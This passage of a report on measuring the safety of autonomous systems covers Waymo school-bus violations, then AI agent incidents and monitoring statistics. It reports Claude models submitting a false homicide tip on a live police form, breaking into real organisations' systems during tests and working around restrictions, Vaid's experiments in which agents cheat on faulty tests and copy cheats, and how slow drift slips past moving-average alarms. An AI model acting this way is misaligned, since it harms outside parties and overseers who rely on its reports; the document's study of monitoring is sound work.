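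The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. A person made this mistake, so a fix aimed at the software's earlier reasoning would not have prevented it. By February there had been at least 24 violations in Austin, at least four of them since the update, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which quotes The Verge.

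On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The number of incidents is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but Waymo also drove many more miles in that period. It drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and about 100 million in the first half of 2026. If 40 incidents came before the fix and 60 after it (invented numbers), the rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6 per million miles. The fix would have cut the rate of incidents by nearly three-quarters without ending them. Encounters with stopped school buses would be a better denominator than miles, since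 few miles involve a school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many such encounters each car had had, which would let it calculate the share that ended in a violation. The answer isn't public.

The crash rate could not have revealed any of this, because no car hit anyone while passing a bus. Waymo's recall report cited the absence of collisions, but this offers little reassurance. By the zero-event bound, with no collisions in 24 violations, the chance of a collision each time could still be as high as 12%. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises a similar argument that Waymo made to a television station. Asked about the latest violation, the company began its answer by claiming that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. The claim may well be right, and it is a reason to keep the cars on the road,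 but it doesn't show whether Waymo had fixed the behaviour around buses.

Reporting rules add to the problem, because robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company reported it the same day, according to NHTSA (2026). But an illegal manoeuvre that hits nobody can go unreported until a camera records it. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over another dangerous behaviour, driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

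### Near misses and hard braking

Waymo's public crash rates combine all software versions since driverless service began, which makes them precise but slow to reflect changes. At the current rate, the fleet has a crash with a serious injury or death about once every five months. If an update doubled that risk, it would take years to detect the increase from the crash count.

Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, measuring the rate of any type of event to within 20% takes about 96 events, so rarer events take longer to measure.

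| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles for 96 events | Time at 3.9 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.011 | 8.7 billion | 43 years |
| Crash with any injury | 0.67 | 143 million | 37 weeks |
| Near miss (invented rate) | 10 | 9.6 million | 2.5 weeks |

A near miss is usually defined by time to collision, which is the distance between two road users divided by their closing speed. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. Hard braking is simpler to record because it needs only a cutoff for how fast the car slows down.

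Both are proxies, so they are useful only if they rise and fall with crashes. There is some evidence that they do for human drivers. In the 2000s, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors for about a year and recorded 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Drivers with more near-crashes tended to have more crashes.

The relationship between hard braking and crashes may not hold after a software update, which is the usual weakness of a surrogate measure. Suppose the old software has ten hard-braking events per million miles and one in 100 ends in a crash, giving 0.10 crashes per million miles. The new software brakes earlier and has 15 hard-braking events per million miles, but only one in 200 ends in a crash. Crashes fall by a quarter, to 0.075 per million miles, but the new software looks worse on this measure because hard braking rises by half. The opposite error,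 where less safe software looks better, is more dangerous. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't brake, so a worse detector could lower the hard-braking rate.

Minor collisions are another possible early sign. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reports changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. A fleet accumulates these minor collisions quickly, but Waymo says there is no reliable human figure to compare them with, since people seldom report a scratch. They can still show whether a fleet is getting better or worse.

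Tracking hard braking would probably not have revealed the problem with school buses either, because the cars pulled away slowly from a stop. A much more specific metric worked, which was how often a car passed a bus with its stop arm out. An operator can build such a metric for any traffic rule that its cars can recognise, but it has to think of the rule first.

### Riders, other traffic and fairness

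Rider ratings would have been little help with the buses. The car in Austin on 12 January had no passenger, and a passenger in a hurry might have been pleased that it didn't wait. The children at risk weren't customers. Rider satisfaction can also conflict with caution more generally. A car that hesitates annoys its rider and holds up traffic, so an operator has a reason to make it more assertive, as Waymo did with priority vehicles.

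Crash data can reflect some of the harm from hesitation, because other drivers may run into a car that stops unexpectedly. Waymo includes such crashes in its totals. They might help explain why rear-end crashes fell less than other types, but Waymo's summary figures don't show which vehicle hit the other. The figures also leave out blocked streets where no collision occurred.

Fairness is harder to measure from crashes than safety is, because it means splitting a small number of events into smaller groups. A car might detect some pedestrians, such as children or people with darker skin, less reliably than others. Waymo's record contains seven injury crashes with pedestrians. If these people belonged to two groups that encountered the cars equally often, a split at least as uneven as six to one would happen by chance about one time in eight, so only a split of seven to nothing would be convincing.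 An operator would do better to compare how early its cars detect people in each group, either in recorded traffic or in staged tests.

Gaps in service are easier to check. Waymo publishes its driverless miles for small areas, so outsiders could compare them with census data to see which neighbourhoods its cars seldom visit. Since Waymo's mileage largely follows demand, a low figure could mean that residents don't want the service, can't afford it or can't get a car to come. Telling these explanations apart would require data on ride requests that Waymo turned down or left waiting, which the published mileage data doesn't include.

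## Agents acting on live websites and in code: what was logged and what was noticed late

Cameras that Waymo didn't control recorded its cars driving past school buses. But when an agent fills in a web form or edits code, the best evidence of what it did is usually in its operator's own logs, where it goes unnoticed until somebody reads them. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed a large number of its logs and published some of what it found.

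Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released on 9 October, groups the behaviour of its Claude models into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

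*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, adds that the cases described in detail arose during tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web search, scientific analysis and data collection. Most were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains as Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. A task-completion metric would reward that behaviour unless a guardrail metric also counted the restrictions the agent ignored.

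Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. That is plausible, but the claim covers only the cases the company found. Anthropic also withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can check very little of the claim, except for one case that police in Philadelphia confirmed.

### The Philadelphia tip

In an automated test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips from the public. Claude submitted a tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic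 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic pointing out that the page contained no description of the killer.

Claude's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything "destructive", but they didn't ban submitting forms. A monitor that compared the log with this list might well have let the false murder tip through, because it would have had to judge whether the tip was "destructive". A list of permitted actions would have been safer, since any form submission not on the list would have been flagged.

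The tip reached the police department's records, but the department's system marked it as spam, for reasons officials didn't explain, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) differs slightly, reporting that the notification email went to spam. Either way, the spam filter limited the harm but also removed the most likely way for an outsider to notice the problem.

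Three separate delays followed.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| To record | Claude submits the tip, 18 July | The action enters the test log, 18 July | Almost none |
| To notice | The action enters the test log, 18 July | Anthropic finds it, 28 September | 72 days |
| To report | Anthropic finds it, 28 September | Anthropic tells the police, 7 October | 9 days |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took nearly nine-tenths of the 81 days to notice the tip, so better logging would not have helped. The remaining nine days, between noticing the tip and reporting it, are harder to excuse than they look, because the police could have deleted the tip within minutes of a phone call. But Anthropic may have spent some of that time checking for similar cases.

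Testing before release protects people from an agent's failures only if the test can't reach them, and this one ran on live websites. The case therefore also weakens a standard argument for such testing, that nobody gets hurt if the agent fails.

Random sampling works well for estimating a rate, but reviewing a random 1% of its test logs the next morning would have given Anthropic only a 1% chance of finding the tip. An operator that wants to warn the people affected has to screen every log, at least with a quick automated check.

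### Searching 481 million transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to a configuration error that connected Claude to the real internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access.

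The company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It had used an AI agent to help find the transcripts, but the search missed some. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

The scan may have been very good at recognising incidents in the transcripts it covered, but it failed because it didn't cover enough of them. A detector's sensitivity doesn't measure coverage, because sensitivity is calculated only on the cases the detector is run on.

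Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

These numbers could support very different incident rates. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate looks about 2,500 times better, mostly because it includes many runs in which Claude had no chance to break into anything. The number of incidents also depends on how an operator counts them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, one model attacked the same company's website in four runs, which could count as one incident or four.

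The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is only mildly reassuring. A scan that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic knew about these four before it designed the scan.

The company published these results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it noticed the Philadelphia tip. The wider search may not have included that run, or the reviewers may have considered a web form too minor to list alongside break-ins. A claim to have found nothing else therefore depends on how severe an event must be to count.

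### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Fortune reports that it is also changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. If it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could cut the delay in noticing from months to seconds, but only for behaviour the classifier detects.

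If "reliably" means catching at least 99% of such actions, Anthropic would have to plant about 300 of them (3 ÷ 0.01) and catch every one to show this with 95% confidence, under the zero-event bound used for robotaxis. The planted actions would also have to resemble the ones Claude will produce next, which is harder to achieve.

Switching off the internet prevents more false tips from tests, but it also makes the tests less realistic, so they may miss problems that appear when customers let Claude browse real websites. According to the forum summary, Anthropic thinks clearer test instructions might have prevented some failures. But people give agents vague instructions every day, so the company says it also relies on training and classifiers.

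### Run length, approvals and interruptions

Incidents are rare, so most measurements of agents describe ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used production data from sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude.

| Metric | Result |
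|---|---|
| How long Claude Code works before stopping | Median about 45 seconds; at the 99.9th percentile, up from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months |
| Sessions in which the user approves every action automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced ones |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| API tool calls that seem to have a person involved in some way | 73% |
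| API tool calls that seem irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Tracking the average run length isn't enough, because the median barely changed between late 2025 and January 2026 while the longest runs nearly doubled. Only one turn in a thousand is that long, but in those turns the agent does the most without anyone stepping in. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. Users may also have come to trust Claude more or given it bigger tasks. The longest runs are probably even longer now.

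Interruptions are the hardest of these metrics to interpret. Experienced users interrupt more often, and they are the people who chose to keep using the product, so an interruption isn't as clear a sign of dissatisfaction as a thumbs-down. Experienced users also approve more actions automatically, letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. New users who check each action have less need to interrupt because they can reject a bad one before it happens.

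Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 10% of turns and people interrupt only when they notice one. If they notice half the mistakes, they interrupt 5% of turns. If they notice 90%, they interrupt 9%, although the agent is no worse and the supervision is much better. A falling interruption rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean fewer mistakes or less attention.

The reasons people interrupt an agent are more useful than the interruption rate. In Anthropic's analysis, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and they interrupted in another 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A further 7% came from people who had received enough help to continue on their own, which is closer to satisfaction than to complaint. An operator could track these categories separately, and could also test how many deliberately planted mistakes people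 catch.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This is good for safety if the questions concern real uncertainties, but an agent that asks about everything would annoy its users and probably teach them to approve its requests without reading them.

The share of irreversible actions, 0.8%, is closer to a safety metric. If such actions were spread evenly, a task with 50 tool calls would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one. Most are presumably harmless, since an irreversible action, such as sending an email, is often exactly what the user asked for. An operator should therefore count the irreversible actions that nobody approved or that went beyond the user's request, such as the Philadelphia tip, which meets both criteria.

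Anthropic relied on Claude to judge whether an action was irreversible and whether a person was involved. When other companies run agents, Anthropic sees individual requests but can't reliably join them into complete runs. It also can't see whether an employee checks each email before the agent sends it, so it knows rather little about how customers supervise the model.

Rates of actual misconduct have a similar problem with units. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, puts the rate of circumventing restrictions below 0.01% of completions, or individual model responses. A long task might involve 200 responses. If each had exactly a 0.01% chance of including a circumvention, independent of the others, about 2% of such tasks would include at least one. A rate per task would be easier for users to understand and wouldn't require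 assuming independence.

### When agents copy one another

That assumption becomes much worse when agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether an automated check had accepted it.

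Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

A developer who tested the agent alone would expect 7% of a team of 16 to cheat, or about one agent. But the chance that at least one of the 16 cheats in the first round is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the check accepts that cheat and everyone sees it, the expected rate in the next round is roughly

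0.69 × 94% + 0.31 × 4% = 66%

This is a simplification, and real teams may share less. In Vaid's teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Follow-up experiments traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. So a single agent's cheating rate depended on its instructions as well as the model, even before copying began.

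Dependence between teammates also makes a clean record less convincing. Suppose a company monitors 100 teams of 16 agents and sees no cheating. If all 1,600 agents were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be 3 ÷ 1,600, or 0.19%. If the correlation between teammates is 0.5, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. This leaves the equivalent of 188 independent agents and raises the limit to 1.6%.

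Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network included one planted cheater. On one problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters reached 30% after three rounds. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Part of that gap could reflect differences other than the neighbour's influence, but the experiments that changed only the shared record are strong evidence that agents do copy one another.

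However, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The results are good evidence that a rate measured on isolated agents can be badly wrong. But they can't show how often this happens in deployed systems, because most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

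The findings on detection matter most for monitoring because they show that a reviewer can catch cheating without containing it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, an excellent result by the usual measures. But the cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

Early warnings helped more than late ones. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that the record hadn't labelled, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after the same warning. Noticing late therefore does more harm in a team, because one event can lead to many before anyone notices. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

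Operators therefore have reason to count teams with at least one violation as well as individual violators, and to compare agents that saw a violation with those that didn't. The comparison requires logs of what each agent read as well as what it did.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will set deadlines for reporting some incidents, mainly for providers of "high-risk" systems, who are usually the companies that developed them. This category covers AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. An agent sold to screen job applicants would generally be high-risk, but a general coding or browsing agent isn't high-risk just because it acts by itself.

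Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Where relevant, the analysis must include the system's interaction with other AI systems, which seems to cover the kind of copying in Vaid's experiments. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred.

| Serious incident | Latest deadline after the company becomes aware |
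|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The sooner providers establish that the system probably caused the incident, the sooner they have to report it, and they can send an incomplete report first. Companies that use a high-risk system also have to monitor it and inform the provider of serious incidents.

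These rules wouldn't have covered the Philadelphia tip, which came from a company's own test in the United States. If they had, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline, because it told the police nine days after finding the tip. The 72 days before it found the tip wouldn't have counted, because the clock starts only when the company becomes aware of the problem. A company with weak monitoring therefore gets more time to report. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by requiring active monitoring, but it sets no maximum time for noticing a problem.

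The Act also requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum would have been long enough for the Philadelphia tip, but might not have been for the January break-in, which Anthropic found in August.

An amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So in practice, Articles 72 and 73 don't yet bind these providers.

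Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Act covers fairness through its clause on fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination. A hiring agent that unlawfully rejected more applicants from one ethnic group could therefore cause a reportable incident, but no one is likely to notice it without comparing rejection rates between groups.

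The evidence on agents offers little help with that. None of Anthropic's four categories concerns fairness, its study of autonomy compares new and experienced users but not social groups, and Vaid studied no human users. Operators could still compare languages, as with refusals. If people who write in Spanish had to correct an agent twice as often as those who write in English, the agent might be serving them worse, or they might just be supervising it more closely. The operator would have to check why they interrupted.

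## A proposal for real-time alarms across several metrics

A rise in how often users interrupt an agent is easier to interpret alongside other metrics from the same hour. If task completion also fell, a fault is more likely. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) turns this idea into an algorithm called Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), which checks an agent's metrics together and raises an alarm when one score or the combination looks abnormal. Shukla's motivation was a review of 84 papers, of which 83% reported capability metrics and only about 30% considered human-centred or economic ones.

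### How the alarm works

AMDM repeats four steps each time new measurements arrive:

1. **Rescale each metric.** Subtract the metric's recent mean and divide by its recent standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread. If task completion has averaged 80% with a standard deviation of four points, a reading of 74% becomes −1.5.
2. **Combine the metrics into five scores.** The scores cover capability, robustness, safety and ethics, human factors, and economics.
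3. **Compare each score with its own moving average.** With a smoothing setting of 0.25, the new average is 0.25 × the new score + 0.75 × the old average. A large enough gap between the score and the average raises an alarm.
4. **Test the combination.** Calculate how far the five scores together lie from their usual centre, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit.

The distance in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how the scores normally move together. For two scores *x* and *y*, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation *ρ* between them, it is

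squared distance = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose the capability and human scores have a correlation of 0.8, because people usually like an agent that completes their tasks. If the scores follow a bell curve, only 1% of normal readings have a squared distance above 9.21, so the operator uses that as the limit.

| Capability score | Human score | Squared distance | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
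| +1.5 | −1.5 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 0 | +2 | 11.1 | Yes |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| −2.5 | −2.5 | 6.9 | No |

The first row best shows why a joint test is useful. The agent is completing more tasks while user satisfaction is falling, perhaps because it has started to close cases without solving them. Neither score is far from normal, so separate checks would probably miss the problem.

The joint test does worse in the other rows. In the second, people like the agent more than usual, and the operator gets an alarm. In the last, both scores have collapsed, but the test raises no alarm because they normally fall together. The distance measures how unusual a combination of scores is, not whether it is good or bad. An operator could fix the first problem by ignoring alarms when every score is at or above normal.

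### The tests

Shukla compared AMDM with static thresholds in simulated runs, each repeated ten times. When an agent drifted from its goal, AMDM raised an alarm after 5.6 seconds, compared with 12.3 seconds for the thresholds. AMDM had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, and the thresholds had a rate of 4.5%.

AMDM did better on both detection delay and false alarms, so it wasn't faster just because it raised more false alarms. But a static threshold can be set at any level, so a fairer test would tune both methods to the same false-alarm rate before comparing their delays. The simulations were also repeated only ten times, and Shukla describes them as simplified.

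Shukla also used 8,400 logged events from one assistant over two weeks. Such a log can show which events would have set off an alarm, but not whether anyone could have used the alarm to prevent harm. Live evaluations of monitoring tools are rare. The code page, *Adaptive Multi‑Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM)*, lists a sample file and a demonstration with four synthetic metrics, covering only capability and safety. It doesn't list the two-week log, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis of those events.

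The log is still useful for estimating how many false alarms a given rate would produce. At AMDM's rate of 1% per event, 8,400 harmless events would produce about 84 false alarms, or six a day. At the thresholds' rate of 4.5%, they would produce 378, or 27 a day. If the assistant had five real incidents in those two weeks and AMDM caught them all, about one in 18 of its alarms would be real.

Six false alarms a day may be tolerable for one assistant, and some would come in clusters that staff could investigate together. But AMDM runs six tests on each event, one for each score and one for the combination. If the tests were independent and each had a 1% false-alarm rate, there would be about 490 false alarms in total, or 35 a day. A company with a million events a day would get thousands of false alarms a day even from a single test.

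### Why a slow decline raises no alarm

A moving average adapts to whatever is happening, including harm. Suppose the safety score falls by *d* at every step. Each new score widens the gap from the average by *d*, and the average then closes a quarter of the gap. The gap stops growing when

0.75 × (gap + *d*) = gap, so gap = 3*d*

If the alarm limit is three standard deviations, the score would have to fall by more than one standard deviation per step to trigger an alarm. If the score falls by 0.01 per step, the gap never exceeds about 0.03, apart from random variation, no matter how far the score eventually falls.

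The rescaling in step 1 makes this worse, because it also uses recent data. Suppose a safety metric with a standard deviation of 1 falls by 0.01 per event, and AMDM rescales it using the last 100 events. After 500 events the metric has fallen by five standard deviations, but its rescaled value has stayed near −0.5 for most of that time because the recent mean fell too. The moving average eventually reaches the same value, and the gap disappears completely.

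This is a serious weakness for harms that build up over weeks or months. AMDM is better suited to sudden breakage, such as a faulty release that makes many tool calls fail within an hour. It also can't detect a problem that was there from the start, because the problem is part of what it treats as normal.

Both weaknesses affect fairness. A group gap that has existed since launch looks normal, and one that widens slowly is as likely to be missed as any other slow decline. AMDM also has no separate fairness score, because it includes fairness in "safety and ethics". Suppose that score averages five independent metrics, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. If the group gap suddenly widens by three standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.6. That is 1.3 times the average's own standard deviation of 0.45, a change few operators would investigate. A separate alarm for each important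 group gap would work better.

### A fixed reference and a running total

The simplest remedy for slow decline is to compare the metric with a fixed level, and to add up small differences instead of judging each reading separately. This is the cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to monitor AI models in mobile networks. For a harm score, the rule is

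new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + harm score − reference level − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. When the total passes a limit, the operator gets an alarm.

The table compares this method with an alarm that goes off whenever a single reading is three standard deviations above the reference. The allowance is 0.25 standard deviations and the limit on the total is 8, which gives both methods the same false-alarm rate. The figures are approximate and assume independent readings that follow a bell curve.

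| | Single-reading alarm | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between false alarms | 740 events | 740 events |
| Delay after harm rises by 0.5 standard deviations | 161 events | 29 events |
| Delay after harm rises by 1 | 44 events | 11 events |
| Delay after harm rises by 3 | 2 events | 3 events |

The cumulative sum detects small changes much faster and large, sudden ones slightly more slowly. It also catches the slow decline. If harm rises by 0.01 standard deviations per event, the total passes 8 after about 65 events.

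Reducing false alarms also adds less delay with the cumulative sum than with the single-reading alarm. Suppose the staff can investigate only one false alarm a week, and the assistant has 600 events a day and six separate tests. Each test can then raise only one false alarm per 25,200 events. For a rise of 0.5 standard deviations, the cumulative sum's delay grows from 29 events to about 57, or a little over two hours of traffic, while the single-reading alarm's delay grows from 161 events to roughly 3,500, or nearly six days.

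Some evidence suggests that accumulation helps on real model outputs. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tuned its detectors to the same false-alarm rate and found that a cumulative sum detected fabricated text about three to four tokens sooner. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses cumulative sums on several signals from an agent's run, and returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint if one of them raises an alarm before the agent delivers its answer.

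The main difficulty is finding a good reference level. If the agent was already harmful when the operator set the level, that degree of harm won't trigger the alarm. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a decline that began on the first turn of a conversation, which left no healthy period to use as a reference. Even after the researchers removed that decline, a cumulative-sum rule developed on one model caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third.

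A fixed level can also go out of date. The refund agent's workload changes after Christmas, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may not suit agents that learn. Someone therefore has to update the level occasionally, preferably after checking that the change was harmless, whereas AMDM updates it automatically without that check.

### Looking often without being fooled

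An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone runs it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If a dashboard repeats the test after every conversation, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance rises above 5%.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested whether a model grader had changed. This matters for any joint alarm, since a stricter grader can make a healthy agent look worse. Li kept 200 answers with fixed human scores and had the current grader rescore one of them at regular intervals. A change in the agent can't affect the grader's scores on these answers, so if those scores change, the grader must have changed.

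Li then compared three tests on simulated streams of 1,200 items. The results below are for a dataset of chatbot answers, with delays given as the median number of items.

| Test | Streams with a false alarm when nothing changed | New grader version: caught, and delay | Stricter grading prompt: caught, and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated at each result | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 |
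| A variant of the cumulative sum, tuned on clean data | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 |
| Always-valid test | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 |

The repeated test was quick, but an operator couldn't have trusted it. The always-valid test took about three to four times as long and was right far more often. The cumulative sum did badly here because the new grader version changed the scores only slightly. On a second dataset, of summaries, the cumulative sum caught the stricter prompt every time and the new grader version 40% of the time, so the gap between the methods depends a lot on the data.

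An always-valid test controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often anyone checks the results. Estimates can be reported with a similar guarantee by using a confidence sequence, a running interval that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the period. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one sample size. Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. One standard type is at best about 1.5 times as wide, so it needs roughly 2.4 times as much data to be equally precise.

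### Betting that a system is unfair

Betting is the most intuitive way to build such a test, and *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applied it to gaps between groups. For example, a sceptic might start with $1 and bet that an agent approves more refunds for Group A than for Group B. Each round uses one decision from each group. If the sceptic stakes 45% of the money each time, it is multiplied by 1.45 when the agent approves A's request and refuses B's, multiplied by 0.55 when the reverse happens, and unchanged otherwise.

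If both groups have the same approval rate, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the sceptic's money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An operator can therefore check after every decision and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

This takes longer when the gap is smaller. If the agent approves 80% of Group A's requests and 60% of Group B's, the sceptic's money typically reaches $20 after about 64 pairs. A gap of ten points takes about 225 pairs, and a gap of five points about 840. These figures assume the best stake for each gap. Real tests take longer because the best stake has to be estimated as the data arrive.

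A gap that appears late takes longer to detect. Suppose the agent approves 70% of each group for the first 200 pairs, and the sceptic keeps making the same bet. The $1 will typically have shrunk to less than a hundredth of a cent. If the 20-point gap then appears, the alarm takes about 265 pairs instead of 64. Chugg and colleagues avoid much of this loss by adjusting the stake as results come in. Another solution is to start a new sceptic with $1 at every step and add up all the sceptics' money. This gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits the average frequency of false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

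Chugg and colleagues tested their method on existing data about credit defaults, the US census and insurance. One version of the method allows for a tiny gap, which most operators would tolerate. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, also tested whether a gap exceeds a tolerated size, but did not claim an exact error guarantee. Their audits often ended without an answer when the true gap was close to the limit. Comparing error rates took more data than comparing approval rates, because only people who were entitled to a positive decision count toward the error rates. An operator who needs a firm answer near the limit may wait a long time, and should decide in advance what to do in the meantime.

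### When the alarm is right and nothing is wrong

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried the restarting method on an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. They had 300 rheumatology notes from the 60 days before a known model update and 190 from the 60 days after. Each observation was the set of edits a clinician made to the draft.

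A team that chooses one measure in advance may pick the wrong one, so Zhou and colleagues let the software learn from past notes what kind of change to bet on. Their method detected the update sooner than monitors with a fixed measure did at the same false-alarm level, and it needed only 30 earlier notes as a reference. They built the test streams from stored notes, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work in live use.

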